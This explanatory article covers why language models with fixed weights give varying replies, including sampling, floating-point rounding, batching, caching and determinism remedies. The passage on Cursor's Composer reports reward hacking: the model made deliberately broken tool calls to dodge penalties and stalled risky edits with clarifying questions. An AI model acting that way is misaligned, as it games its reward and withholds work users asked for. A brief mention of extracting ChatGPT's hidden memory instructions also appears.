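# Why a language model with fixed weights is still hard to predict

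## What stays fixed and what varies when a language model runs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each have one at their core. It contains a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. These numbers are set during training, when a computer runs the network over enormous amounts of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions. When training ends, the developer saves the weights and uses the same ones for everyone on that version of the model.

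A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but its behaviour is still hard to know in advance. A chatbot often gives different answers when asked the same question twice, and developers regularly learn how a model handles a new kind of request by trying it. The easiest way to see how much the weights leave undetermined is to follow how the model produces a single word.

### From a context to the next word

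Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Kettle" might be one token and "unforeseeable" three or four. Each model has a fixed list of possible tokens, called its vocabulary, with tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries.

A model's context is all the text it has as input at a given moment. In a chat product, that includes the user's latest message, the earlier conversation, any documents or search results, instructions from the company that the user usually doesn't see, and the part of the reply the model has already produced.

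A forward pass is one run of the network's arithmetic over the context. It produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the context is "The kettle is on the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "stove" with a logit of 2, "hob" with 1 and "table" with 0. The software turns these scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. The three powers are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

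The software then chooses the next token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the token with the highest logit. Chat products more commonly draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "stove" comes up about two times in three. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the context and runs the network again. If the draw gave "hob", the next forward pass computes new logits from "The kettle is on the hob". This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the reply, or until the reply reaches a length limit.

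The weights don't change during this loop. They determine a probability distribution over next tokens for each possible context, and the model samples each token of its reply from one of these distributions. Any particular wording is usually improbable, even when each token is very likely. If every token in a 100-token reply had a probability of 0.9, that exact reply would appear about once in 38,000 tries.

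### Temperature and cut-offs

Most systems let their operator make the draw more or less adventurous. The main dial is the temperature, T, which divides every logit before the softmax:

p(token) = exp(logit / T) / sum of exp(logit / T) over all tokens

With the three kettle tokens it works like this:

| Token | Logit | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 2 | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
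| hob | 1 | 0.307 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| table | 0 | 0.186 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Only the differences between logits matter here; adding 10 to all three would leave the table unchanged. The odds of "stove" against "hob" are exp(gap / T), where the gap is the highest logit minus the second-highest. With a gap of 1, that is 2.7 to 1 at temperature 1, 7.4 to 1 at temperature 0.5, and about 22,000 to 1 at temperature 0.1. As the temperature falls towards zero the draw becomes greedy decoding. (Nobody can divide by zero, so software generally treats "temperature 0" as an instruction to skip the draw and take the top token.)

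Operators often also apply a cut-off, because the many very unlikely tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 together still have some probability of being chosen. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. At temperature 1, a top-k of 2 removes "table" and leaves "stove" at 0.731 and "hob" at 0.269. A top-p of 0.9 gives the same result here, because the original probabilities of "stove" and "hob", 0.665 and 0.245, add up to 0.910. Top-k always keeps the same number of tokens, while top-p keeps one when that token has nearly all the probability and hundreds when the probability is spread widely.

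These settings change the tokens' probabilities, but which token is drawn also depends on the random numbers.

### Sampling as arithmetic

It is tempting to think of the random draw as the place where the machine stops being a machine. A piece of mathematics known as the Gumbel-max trick is a good cure for that. For each token in the vocabulary, take a random number u between 0 and 1 and convert it to

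g = −ln(−ln u)

Then add g to the token's logit divided by the temperature, and pick the token with the largest sum:

chosen token = argmax (logit / T + g)

Here "argmax" means "whichever token gives the biggest value". This rule picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. To see why, treat each token's −ln u as a random waiting time that averages 1. Picking the largest sum is the same as dividing each waiting time by that token's exp(logit / T) and picking the token with the shortest result. A token's chance of having the shortest result is its exp(logit / T) divided by the total for all tokens. In the example, these values are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, so the first token is picked with probability 7.389 / 11.107, which is the 0.665 from before.

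Suppose u is 0.5 for "stove", 0.9 for "hob" and 0.3 for "table". The g values are then 0.367, 2.250 and −0.186. At temperature 1 the sums are 2.367, 3.250 and −0.186, so "hob" is chosen. If the temperature is lowered to 0.5 and the three random numbers stay the same, the sums become 4.367, 4.250 and −0.186, so "stove" is chosen. Once the values of u are fixed, the calculation always gives the same word at a given temperature.

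Computers usually generate "random" numbers, such as the values of u, by formula from a starting value called the seed, so the same seed gives the same numbers. The Software Security Group at Reliable Software Technologies used this to work out the numbers behind the shuffle in an online poker program, and could then consistently predict the hands before they were dealt.

Researchers hold the noise fixed to study what a model would have written under other circumstances. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives each token its own noise variable, which fixes the state of the sampler at that step. If the noise stays the same and the probabilities change, the Gumbel-max rule can switch from the original token to another only if the other has become more likely relative to the original. This happened in the kettle example, where the lower temperature raised the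 odds of "stove" over "hob". *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies this idea to student writing. The method recovers the noise behind an existing text, changes the target score in the prompt, and replays the same noise, which steers the new text towards the new score while keeping it similar to the old one.

A seed is only sure to reproduce a reply if the same code uses it to draw the words. A softmax gives probabilities but doesn't specify how to draw from them. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) makes this point before choosing the Gumbel form. A program could instead take a single random number u between 0 and 1 and add up the word probabilities in order until the total exceeds u. With u = 0.7, it would pass "stove", where the total is 0.665, and stop at "hob". Both methods are correct and give "stove" 66.5 percent of the time, but the same seed can lead them to different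 words.

### Four inputs to every reply

All of this fits in one line:

output = F(weights, context, sampling noise, arithmetic order)

F is the whole procedure, including the network's design, the temperature, any cut-offs and the loop that feeds each token back in. Two runs can produce different outputs only if F or at least one of its four inputs has changed, and the user often has little way to tell which.

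Users of a closed commercial model can't see its weights. They choose a model by name and trust that the name still refers to the same weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep the file, so they can be sure its weights haven't changed. Users write part of the context, which also includes the company's instructions and any retrieved material. They generally can't see the sampling noise in a chat window, but some programming interfaces accept a seed, and someone who runs a model on their own machine can set one.

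Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a logit. The order depends on the hardware, the software and how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes how this causes confusion over the word "deterministic". The server's forward pass always produces the same results for exactly the same set of requests. But a user sends only one of those requests, and the server groups it with other people's in batches whose size varies with the load. The operator counts those other requests as part of the input, but the user doesn't, so the server looks random to the user.

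### Deterministic does not mean predictable

A process is deterministic if the same inputs always give the same output. Predictability is a separate property and depends partly on the person predicting, because someone must be able to state the output, or its probability, before running the model on that input.

A deterministic process can still be hard to predict. Programmers use a function called SHA-256 to compute a short fingerprint of a file. The function is deterministic and its algorithm is public, but the only known way to find a new file's fingerprint is to compute it. Randomness doesn't always prevent prediction, either. A model that samples at random may give one token a probability of 0.9999 in some context, and a person who has learned that this is typical of such contexts can predict the next token with confidence.

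Laplace's demon is the classic image for the gap. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse it all. It would see the future as plainly as the past. Laplace did not think humans could come close to this. The demon illustrates what determinism would allow in principle, not what anyone can do with the knowledge they have.

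A language model's developer can be in something like the position of Laplace's demon. The weights are a finite list of numbers, and the developer can record the context and the noise and, with enough care, control the arithmetic. Physicists' objections to the demon, such as quantum chance and the need for infinitely precise measurements, don't apply at the level of the program. With this knowledge, the developer can run the model again and get the same answer, which is very useful for finding faults. It is less useful for prediction, because a prediction is supposed to come before the run. Forecasting the answer without running the model requires a shortcut, and for some processes there may be none, a property called computational irreducibility. The developer also lacks the context for future runs, because next month's users haven't typed their messages yet.

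How much this matters depends on what one is trying to predict. Predicting an exact reply takes all four inputs, and one wrong token early on can make the rest of the prediction wrong, because every later step depends on it. Few people outside debugging and research need the exact wording. Usually they care about some feature of the reply, such as whether the sum is right or whether the model refuses, and many different wordings share the same feature.

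The distribution of replies to one given context is easier to predict, because the noise averages out and no longer has to be known. Over a thousand runs of the kettle prompt at temperature 1, "stove" will come up about 665 times, and almost always between 620 and 710, even though nobody can say which word the 412th run will give without the random numbers. One forward pass gives the whole distribution for a single next token, but the distribution over full replies is much harder to compute. The chance that a shop's chatbot promises a refund is the sum of the probabilities of every possible reply that contains such a promise, in any wording, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 there are 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens. In practice, people estimate that chance by running the model many times and counting the replies that promise a refund.

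Safety testers and regulators would most like to predict behaviour over all inputs, for example that the model never reveals a customer's address, whatever anyone types. The weights determine this behaviour in the sense that they fix a distribution for every context. But with the same vocabulary there are 10^100 possible contexts of just 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Tests can also miss rare behaviour. Something that happens in one reply in a million has about a 99 percent chance of not appearing in 10,000 test runs, but would happen roughly a thousand times in a billion replies. Success with one of these prediction targets also doesn't guarantee success with the others. For example, reproducing yesterday's reply exactly doesn't show what the model will do if the user adds a comma.

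### How fixed the weights are

So far, the weights have been the only thing that stays fixed. But the weights behind a product often change over weeks or months, even if those of a given model do not.

Developers fine-tune their models, training them further on new examples, and release new versions. Customers can also adjust some models. On Google's Vertex AI platform, for example, businesses can adjust Gemini with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen and adds a small set of new, trainable ones, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. Each such change replaces the first input in the formula, so what people learned about the old model may no longer apply. Users can't always tell when this has happened. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026)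 describes the standard sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and adds that companies disclose little about how often they update the models they serve.

The fastest publicly known schedule for updating a model's weights is probably that of Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours that collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, converts the users' responses into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and deploys it. A programmer could therefore work with two or three different sets of weights in one day. In a comparison test, the method made users 3.13 percent less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up. It also produced unintended behaviour. Because the training data left out invalid tool calls (a tool call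 is a request to, for instance, read a file), the model learned to avoid a penalty by making broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the team had to change the reward to stop the rate of edits from collapsing. In all the updates that Jackson and colleagues describe, the weights change between requests and stay fixed while the model writes a reply.

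Memory features mostly leave the weights unchanged and instead add text to the model's context, though they can look a lot like learning. When ChatGPT first gained a memory in February 2024, the programmer Willison (2024) got it to print its hidden instructions. They described a tool for writing down facts about the user, which would then appear "in the model set context below" in later conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes a more elaborate system, in which a background process goes through a user's past chats and writes an up-to-date memory to use as context in new ones. Anthropic's *Dreams*, a page of its technical documentation, describes a similar process for developers. The process reads an existing store of notes and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new, tidier store, which the developer can attach to future sessions or discard.

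So a chatbot that seems to have got to know someone is, as far as these documents show, the same function with a longer input. This makes its responses harder to predict, because two people who type the same question may be sending very different contexts. They also can't fully inspect the difference. According to an OpenAI help page, the memory summary shown to users does not necessarily include every detail the memory can draw on, and choosing "Don't mention this again" makes references to a fact less frequent without deleting its source.

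Some research systems do change the network's parameters as they read. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes updating a small subset of the parameters on the input itself. The model predicts each token of the prompt from the tokens before it, and the actual token serves as the correct answer. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "slow" parameters, which come from training and stay fixed in use, from "fast" weights, which belong to one sequence of text and change as the model goes through it. If the fast weights start from the same values each time, they are a result of the slow weights and the context, so the four-input formula still holds. It would fail, or at least need another term, if changes caused by one user's text carried over to the next user.

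Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tested a simple way of updating weights during use on several current open models. Each model predicted 128 tokens of a book, took one small training step on them, and moved on to the next 128. The weights returned to their original values at the start of each new document. In models with the usual kind of attention (the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones), this cut the error in next-token prediction by 5 to 8 percent while changing the size of the updated weights by only about 0.2 percent. In two hybrid models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B, the error fell by less than 1 percent. Saka's explanation is that three-quarters of the blocks in these models already carry an internal state that adapts with every token, so the extra step could add little. Fast weights in this broad sense are therefore already part of ordinary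 open models.

However, the gains were in style and vocabulary. The models answered questions about a document less accurately when most of it was out of reach, and updating the weights recovered none of the lost accuracy. When Saka tried to write specific facts into the weights by the same kind of training, the model recalled 30 percent of them, compared with 80 percent when the facts were in the context, and its score on a set of school-level maths problems fell by 36 to 38 points. A gentler method, which trained the model to imitate how it behaved with the information in its context, avoided that damage. The models were fairly small and the training methods simple, but the results help explain why companies keep memories as text.

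As of late 2026, no leading chat product appears to change its trained weights during a conversation. *The sleep framework*, an October 27 post from Google Research, describes deployed models as "largely static" and proposes a way for them to take in new knowledge during a separate "sleep" phase. Companies don't publish enough about their systems to rule out an exception, and a user would struggle to detect one because a changed weight and a changed note in a hidden context can lead to the same unexpected response.

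## Repeated runs with sampling turned off

Greedy decoding removes the random draw from text generation, but the same weights and context still often produce different replies. In September 2025, Horace He and Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, at temperature zero. Each reply was 1,000 tokens long, and they got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would differ at least 92 percent of the time.

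The first 102 tokens were the same in every reply. After "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The replies diverged again at later points, giving 80 different versions in total. The weights, the prompt and the rule for picking tokens never changed, so the differences must have come from the order in which the arithmetic was done.

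### Why the order of addition matters

In school arithmetic, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c). This property is known as associativity, and computer addition doesn't have it. Here is what the programming language Python gives for two versions of the same sum, where 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1

Computers store most numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the size. Python's version holds about 16 digits. The exact value of 1e20 + 0.1 needs 22, so the computer rounds it to 1e20, and the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 is kept.

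Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, rounds to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The difference is usually much smaller than this. Thinking Machines took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, summed them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within about 10^-16 of zero.

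Language models mostly calculate with fewer digits than Python does, because shorter numbers take up less memory. The FP32 format stores the fractional part of a number in 23 bits, FP16 in 10, and BF16, which is very common, in 7. Each bit removed doubles the gap between neighbouring numbers, so a logit between 8 and 16 moves in steps of 0.0625 in BF16, about 0.008 in FP16 and about 0.000001 in FP32.

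Every logit is the result of a long series of sums, many with thousands of terms, so changing their order can easily move it by a step or two. This usually doesn't change which token is chosen, because the top token is well ahead. If the top two are almost level, the change can swap them, which is called a token flip. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, report an example from two BF16 runs of the same question. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" had 43.91 percent. In the second, "have" was ahead by 46.65 percent to 46.64. By the softmax formula, "know" went from leading by about 0.125 logits, which is only one or two BF16 steps, to trailing very slightly.

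### How a busy server changes the sums

The order of additions can change even when the program stays the same. Most language models run on GPUs, chips with many cores that work in parallel. The small programs that do each calculation on a GPU, called kernels, divide the work among the cores in whatever way is fastest for a job of that size. The server's batches of requests vary in size with the load, so the kernels often change how they divide the work. This can affect long sums in three parts of a forward pass.

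The simplest case is normalization, which rescales the activations for each token to a standard size. The common version, RMSNorm, needs the average of their squares. When the batch has many tokens, each core takes one token and adds up its squares from start to finish. When the batch has only a few tokens, this would leave most of the cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each token's activations into pieces, gives the pieces to different cores and adds the subtotals at the end.

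Matrix multiplication works in a similar way. Every number in the result is a sum of products, and each core normally computes all the sums in one rectangular block of the result. A small batch may have too few blocks for all the cores, in which case the kernel can split individual sums between cores. GPUs also have special circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers, with different instructions for different block sizes, and each instruction may add in a different order. For a batch of one, the fastest kernels usually don't use these circuits.

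Attention adds up contributions from the whole text so far. A model writing a reply processes only one new token per request at a time. This is too little work to fill a GPU, so the kernel divides the earlier tokens among several cores. If it splits 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces, each piece has 250. On a busier server, it may use fewer, larger pieces. Thinking Machines used a fixed piece size, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

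This is how other users' requests can change a reply, even though none of their content enters it. The server lacks batch invariance, so a request's result can depend on how many other requests are processed with it. Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant kernels, and with them all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical.

### Thread order or batch size

Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the changes in order to thread scheduling, meaning that the order of a sum depends on which of the GPU's parallel workers finishes first. In that case, even the same batch on the same machine could give different results from one moment to the next, and the operator couldn't do much about it. Thinking Machines agree that this happens with atomic adds, where many cores add to the same place in memory in no fixed order. But they point out that the forward pass of a language model normally contains no atomic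 adds. When they multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results matched to the last bit.

Later experiments favour the batch-size explanation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each test text alone twice before putting it in a batch, and the top token never differed between the two solo runs. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports a larger test, in which 80 multi-step tasks were run twice in each of ten set-ups, one request at a time and with no reuse of earlier calculations. All 277,280 tokens and their probabilities were identical across the two runs. A race between threads would almost certainly have shown up in that many tokens.

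Thread order could still matter in at least one case, when vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, runs models customized with LoRA in its ordinary mode. *Batch Invariance*, a page of vLLM's documentation, lists the changes that its deterministic mode makes. One of them replaces atomic adds in the calculation for LoRA's extra weights with sums in a fixed order.

The main results of Yuan and colleagues hold under either explanation. They tested four models on maths and coding problems in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Scores varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. On the maths competition AIME'24, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. In BF16,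 the standard deviation of its reply length averaged about 9,200 tokens per problem.

The standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30 and each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points in BF16, even though rounding made over 90 percent of its replies differ somewhere between configurations. Still, many researchers report a single greedy run on a small test, where a lead of a few points may come from the hardware.

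Both groups accept that rounding is the underlying cause and that it changes a reply only where the top tokens are nearly tied. They disagree about what sets the order of the sums, which affects the remedy. If batch size sets it, someone can control the output by controlling the batch or by using kernels whose results don't depend on it.

### Flips happen at near-ties

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how close the logits of the top two tokens have to be for batching to change which token ranks first. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, on the same texts alone and in a batch of 32, using FP16. Over 32,640 steps, the top token changed 62 times, or 0.19 percent. All 62 changes happened at steps where the gap between the top two logits was below 0.05. Only 1,405 steps had a gap that small, and the top token stayed the same at most of them.

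The size of the rounding noise depended almost entirely on the number format. The smallest shifts in the gap were 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 times as large in FP16 as in FP32. These ratios are exactly 2^3 and 2^13, as expected from differences of 3 and 13 fraction bits between the formats. On one GPU, the same 32,640 steps produced 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. Increasing the batch size from 2 to 64 changed the typical size of the noise by only 3 percent.

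The 0.05 figure comes from one small model in FP16, so it is not a general limit. The same two researchers saw flips in BF16 at gaps as large as 0.875.

They also found that a model can be batch-invariant by accident. With texts of 512 tokens, a BF16 version of the same model showed no noise at any batch size they tried. With texts of 384 tokens, more than half of the steps showed noise in batches of 8 and 16, and none did in batches of 32. Someone who tested only 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that the server was deterministic, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without the text length and batch size.

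In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured flips in five larger models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on maths and coding problems in BF16. Between 0.3 and 1.3 percent of steps flipped. They counted steps in each reply only up to the first flip, because after that the two runs are continuing different texts. In four of the models, the token from the other run was always among the top three candidates.

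Chu and colleagues also found that rounding errors didn't gradually build up before two runs diverged. They compared the runs' key-value caches, where a model stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The difference between the caches stayed flat until the runs first chose different tokens, then jumped, by a factor of more than 40 in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. That first difference occurs when two tokens are nearly tied and the runs choose differently, and every later token then depends on different preceding text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that Llama-3.1-8B often wrote hundreds of identical tokens before the first difference, after which the two texts usually differed again almost at once.

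### How flips add up over a reply

A flip rate of 0.3 percent per step can affect most long replies because each reply has many steps. If every step had an independent 0.3 percent chance of a flip, the chance of getting through n steps without one would be 0.997^n. For 1,000 tokens that is 0.0496, so 95 percent of replies would contain at least one flip. Half would have one by token 231. At 1.3 percent per step, half would have one by token 53.

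The assumption of independence works surprisingly well in one experiment. On school maths questions, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 197 flips over about 30,000 steps, in replies that averaged 119 tokens. The same calculation predicts that 54 percent of the replies will differ between a solo run and a batch of 32, and they measured 53.8 percent.

Other measurements are very different. Gond and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same machines with 4,096 requests from each of several sources, and counted how often their system had to correct a reply because of a rounding difference. It made 3,351 corrections in roughly 800,000 tokens (about 0.4 percent) when the input was scientific papers, 96 in about the same number of tokens for a collection of ordinary chats, and none in a million tokens for one set of artificial prompts.

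Much of this probably comes from the text. A near-tie occurs when two continuations are about equally good, which is rare in a passage where the continuation is usually obvious. Near-ties may also cluster, giving some replies several flips and others none, so fewer replies are affected at a given average rate. Load also matters. In another test with ordinary chats, requests arrived at 12 per second instead of all being available from the start, and the system redid 6.81 percent of its tokens, compared with 0.32 percent in the earlier test, even though it checked shorter stretches of text.

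Another reason the 1,000 Feynman runs gave only 80 different texts is that two runs can differ only if their arithmetic differs, and a server has a limited number of ways to do the sums. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got exactly the same statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the same kernels handled all three.

### Caches and compressed weights

Running one request at a time removes the effect of other people's requests, but not every difference in the order of calculations. Many servers also use prefix caching, which reuses stored results when a new request starts with text the server has recently processed. This saves a lot of computation for an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools, because an agent resends the whole record of the task at every step. But the stored results came from calculations of a different size, so they can differ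 slightly from freshly calculated ones.

*Same Request, Different Answer* measures this on 80 agent tasks, with greedy decoding and a batch size of one. For Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary 16-bit weights, turning on prefix caching changed what the agent did in 37.4 percent of tasks, averaged over ten random task orders. With weights compressed to about 4 bits each, which many people use to fit a model on their own computer, the figure was 82.5 percent.

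Compression increased the noise from a typical 0.028 logits to 0.16, but it didn't create more near-ties. About 0.6 percent of tokens had a gap below 0.1 with or without compression. The researchers then expanded the 4-bit weights back into a 16-bit file, which kept the rounded values but used the 16-bit kernels for the arithmetic. The share of changed tasks fell to 33.4 percent, so most of the extra instability came from the way the serving program, llama.cpp, calculates with compressed weights. Its kernels for compressed weights also round the activations to 8 bits, which may be part of the reason, but the experiment didn't separate that from other differences between the kernels.

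llama.cpp also has a second cache, on by default, which stores whole conversations. When the researchers repeated the 80 tasks on the same server, 31 of them came out differently with this cache on and only one with it off. When they restored the caches to the same state before each run, every repeat matched. The server was deterministic all along, but its output depended on what it had processed earlier, and that isn't part of the request. In the four-input formula, the state of the cache acts through the arithmetic order.

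The changes had little effect on whether answers were right. On 500 school maths questions with 4-bit weights, prefix caching changed the text of 45.4 percent of the answers. Only 12 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and 453 were correct without the cache and 459 with it, a difference well within chance. The agent tasks don't show whether this holds for longer jobs, because models of this size failed most of them either way.

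### What it costs to get the same reply every time

The most direct remedy is to calculate in FP32, which makes rounding errors so small that they rarely matter. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, 2.2 percent of the reasoning model's MATH500 replies still differed between configurations. They also offer a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before use. LayerCast needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32 and is nearly as stable, with under 3.4 percent of replies differing. However, Chu and colleagues found that LayerCast made Llama-3.1-8B take about four and a half times as long as it did with BF16.

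Batch-invariant kernels keep the short number formats and fix the order instead. Thinking Machines timed theirs on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. The ordinary version of vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55, and a better attention kernel brought that down to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35 percent for SGLang, another open-source serving program.

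This approach slows down every request in the batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a reproducible reply, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens with the fast kernels. After every few dozen tokens, it checks them by running that stretch through the model again, in a forward pass that always has the same size and so always adds numbers in the same order. If the two versions agree, the user gets the tokens. Otherwise, the system keeps everything up to the first mismatch, uses the token from the check at that point, discards the rest and continues from there. Checking takes fairly little time because a GPU can process many known tokens at once, and requests that don't need it can skip it. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens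 per second.

Chu and colleagues check only the steps where the logit gap is small. For Llama-3.1-8B, they checked 18.56 percent of steps, and every reply in their test matched the reference. They had to find the threshold by trial. A threshold of 2 logits still missed some flips, so they needed 4. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B they needed 16, which meant checking about half of all steps, and this took longer than checking every token with LLM-42. A threshold found this way is not guaranteed to work on other texts.

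Large models often run on several GPUs that each hold a slice of the weights. The GPUs compute subtotals and then combine them, so using four GPUs instead of two also changes how the numbers are grouped. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on AIME'24 problems with 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs and three batch sizes, sampling with a fixed seed. In ordinary BF16, all 12 combinations gave different replies. With batch-invariant kernels, there were still 7.87 different replies per problem on average. Their solution adds numbers in a fixed tree, first in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, and so on. The tree keeps the same shape on any of these numbers of GPUs, and with it all 12 combinations gave the same reply.

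All these methods change how the server calculates. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried changing the weights instead, so that the model would have fewer near-ties. During fine-tuning they added a penalty whenever the gap between the top two tokens was smaller than a margin m:

penalty = max(0, m − logit gap)

They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the noise they saw, because in the worst case noise of that size lowers the top logit and raises the runner-up by the same amount. On school maths questions, the share of replies that differed between a solo run and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8 percent with ordinary fine-tuning to 38.1 percent with the penalty. Accuracy also fell, from 35.94 to 33.06 percent. The remaining flips happened at the same typical gap as before, because training doesn't change the hardware noise. The benefit didn't carry over from maths to programming.

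The figures in the table come from tests on different models and hardware, so only the two from Chu and colleagues are directly comparable.

| Remedy | What it does | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | makes the rounding very small | about twice the time and memory of BF16 (Yuan and colleagues) |
| Batch-invariant kernels | fix the order for any batch size | 62 percent more time at first (Thinking Machines), later 34 percent (LMSYS) |
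| LLM-42 | checks every token and corrects mismatches | 65 percent more time with Llama-3.1-8B (Chu and colleagues) |
| MarginGate | checks only the near-ties | 29 percent more time in the same test (Chu and colleagues) |
| Tree-ordered sums with batch-invariant kernels | fix the order for any batch size and number of GPUs | 22 to 63 percent more time (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Fine-tuning for wider gaps | makes near-ties rarer | 2.9 points of accuracy (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty) |

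The two big open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have a deterministic mode that the operator has to turn on. vLLM's version is still in beta and may reduce speed. In a student project, *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) found that none of the small models they tried was batch-invariant with vLLM's initial code for the mode. vLLM's mode once supported only two recent series of NVIDIA chips, but it now also works on older NVIDIA chips and on AMD and Intel hardware, and the developers have tested it with several dozen models. There is also a vLLM version for Huawei's Ascend chips. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists six supported attention programs, and its mode also covers sampling at temperatures above zero if the user supplies a seed.

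People who run a model themselves can use these modes, but customers of a commercial interface benefit only if the provider has switched them on. The modes guarantee identical results only on a single set-up. Thinking Machines note that a different GPU or a new software version may still give a different result, so replacing the hardware can change some replies even though the weights stay the same.

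## Repeated runs of the same prompt with sampling turned on

Most chat products draw each token at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies even on a server that always does its arithmetic in the same order. Researchers measure how often each kind of reply comes up by sending the prompt many times.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model, a job description and a candidate's CV and asked whether to offer an interview. They ran each prompt 100 times with sampling turned on. Eight of the prompts gave mixed answers, with an average of 46.3 percent yes. An employer who ran one of these prompts once could easily get the opposite answer on the next try.

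Counting outputs over repeated runs gives only an estimate of their probabilities. If a model outputs yes with probability p, the share of yeses in n runs typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For a probability near one half, that is 9 percentage points with 30 runs, 5 points with 100 and 1.6 points with 1,000. Measuring rare behaviour takes far more runs or a different method.

How to measure variation between runs depends on how the model is used. For agents, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency of outcome, of path (which actions the agent takes, and in what order) and of cost. An agent can succeed on every run but take a different path each time, which makes it harder to audit and its costs harder to budget for.

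### One token can change the answer

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled at every token to find where in a reply the runs diverge, which counting final answers doesn't show. They first had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write one answer to a question. At each position in that answer, they listed the tokens that had at least a 5 percent chance of coming next. They added each of these tokens to the text before that position and had the model finish the reply 30 times per token. A second model extracted the final answers. Weighting these by the probability of the token that led to them gives the outcome distribution at that position, which is the chance of each final answer given the text so far.

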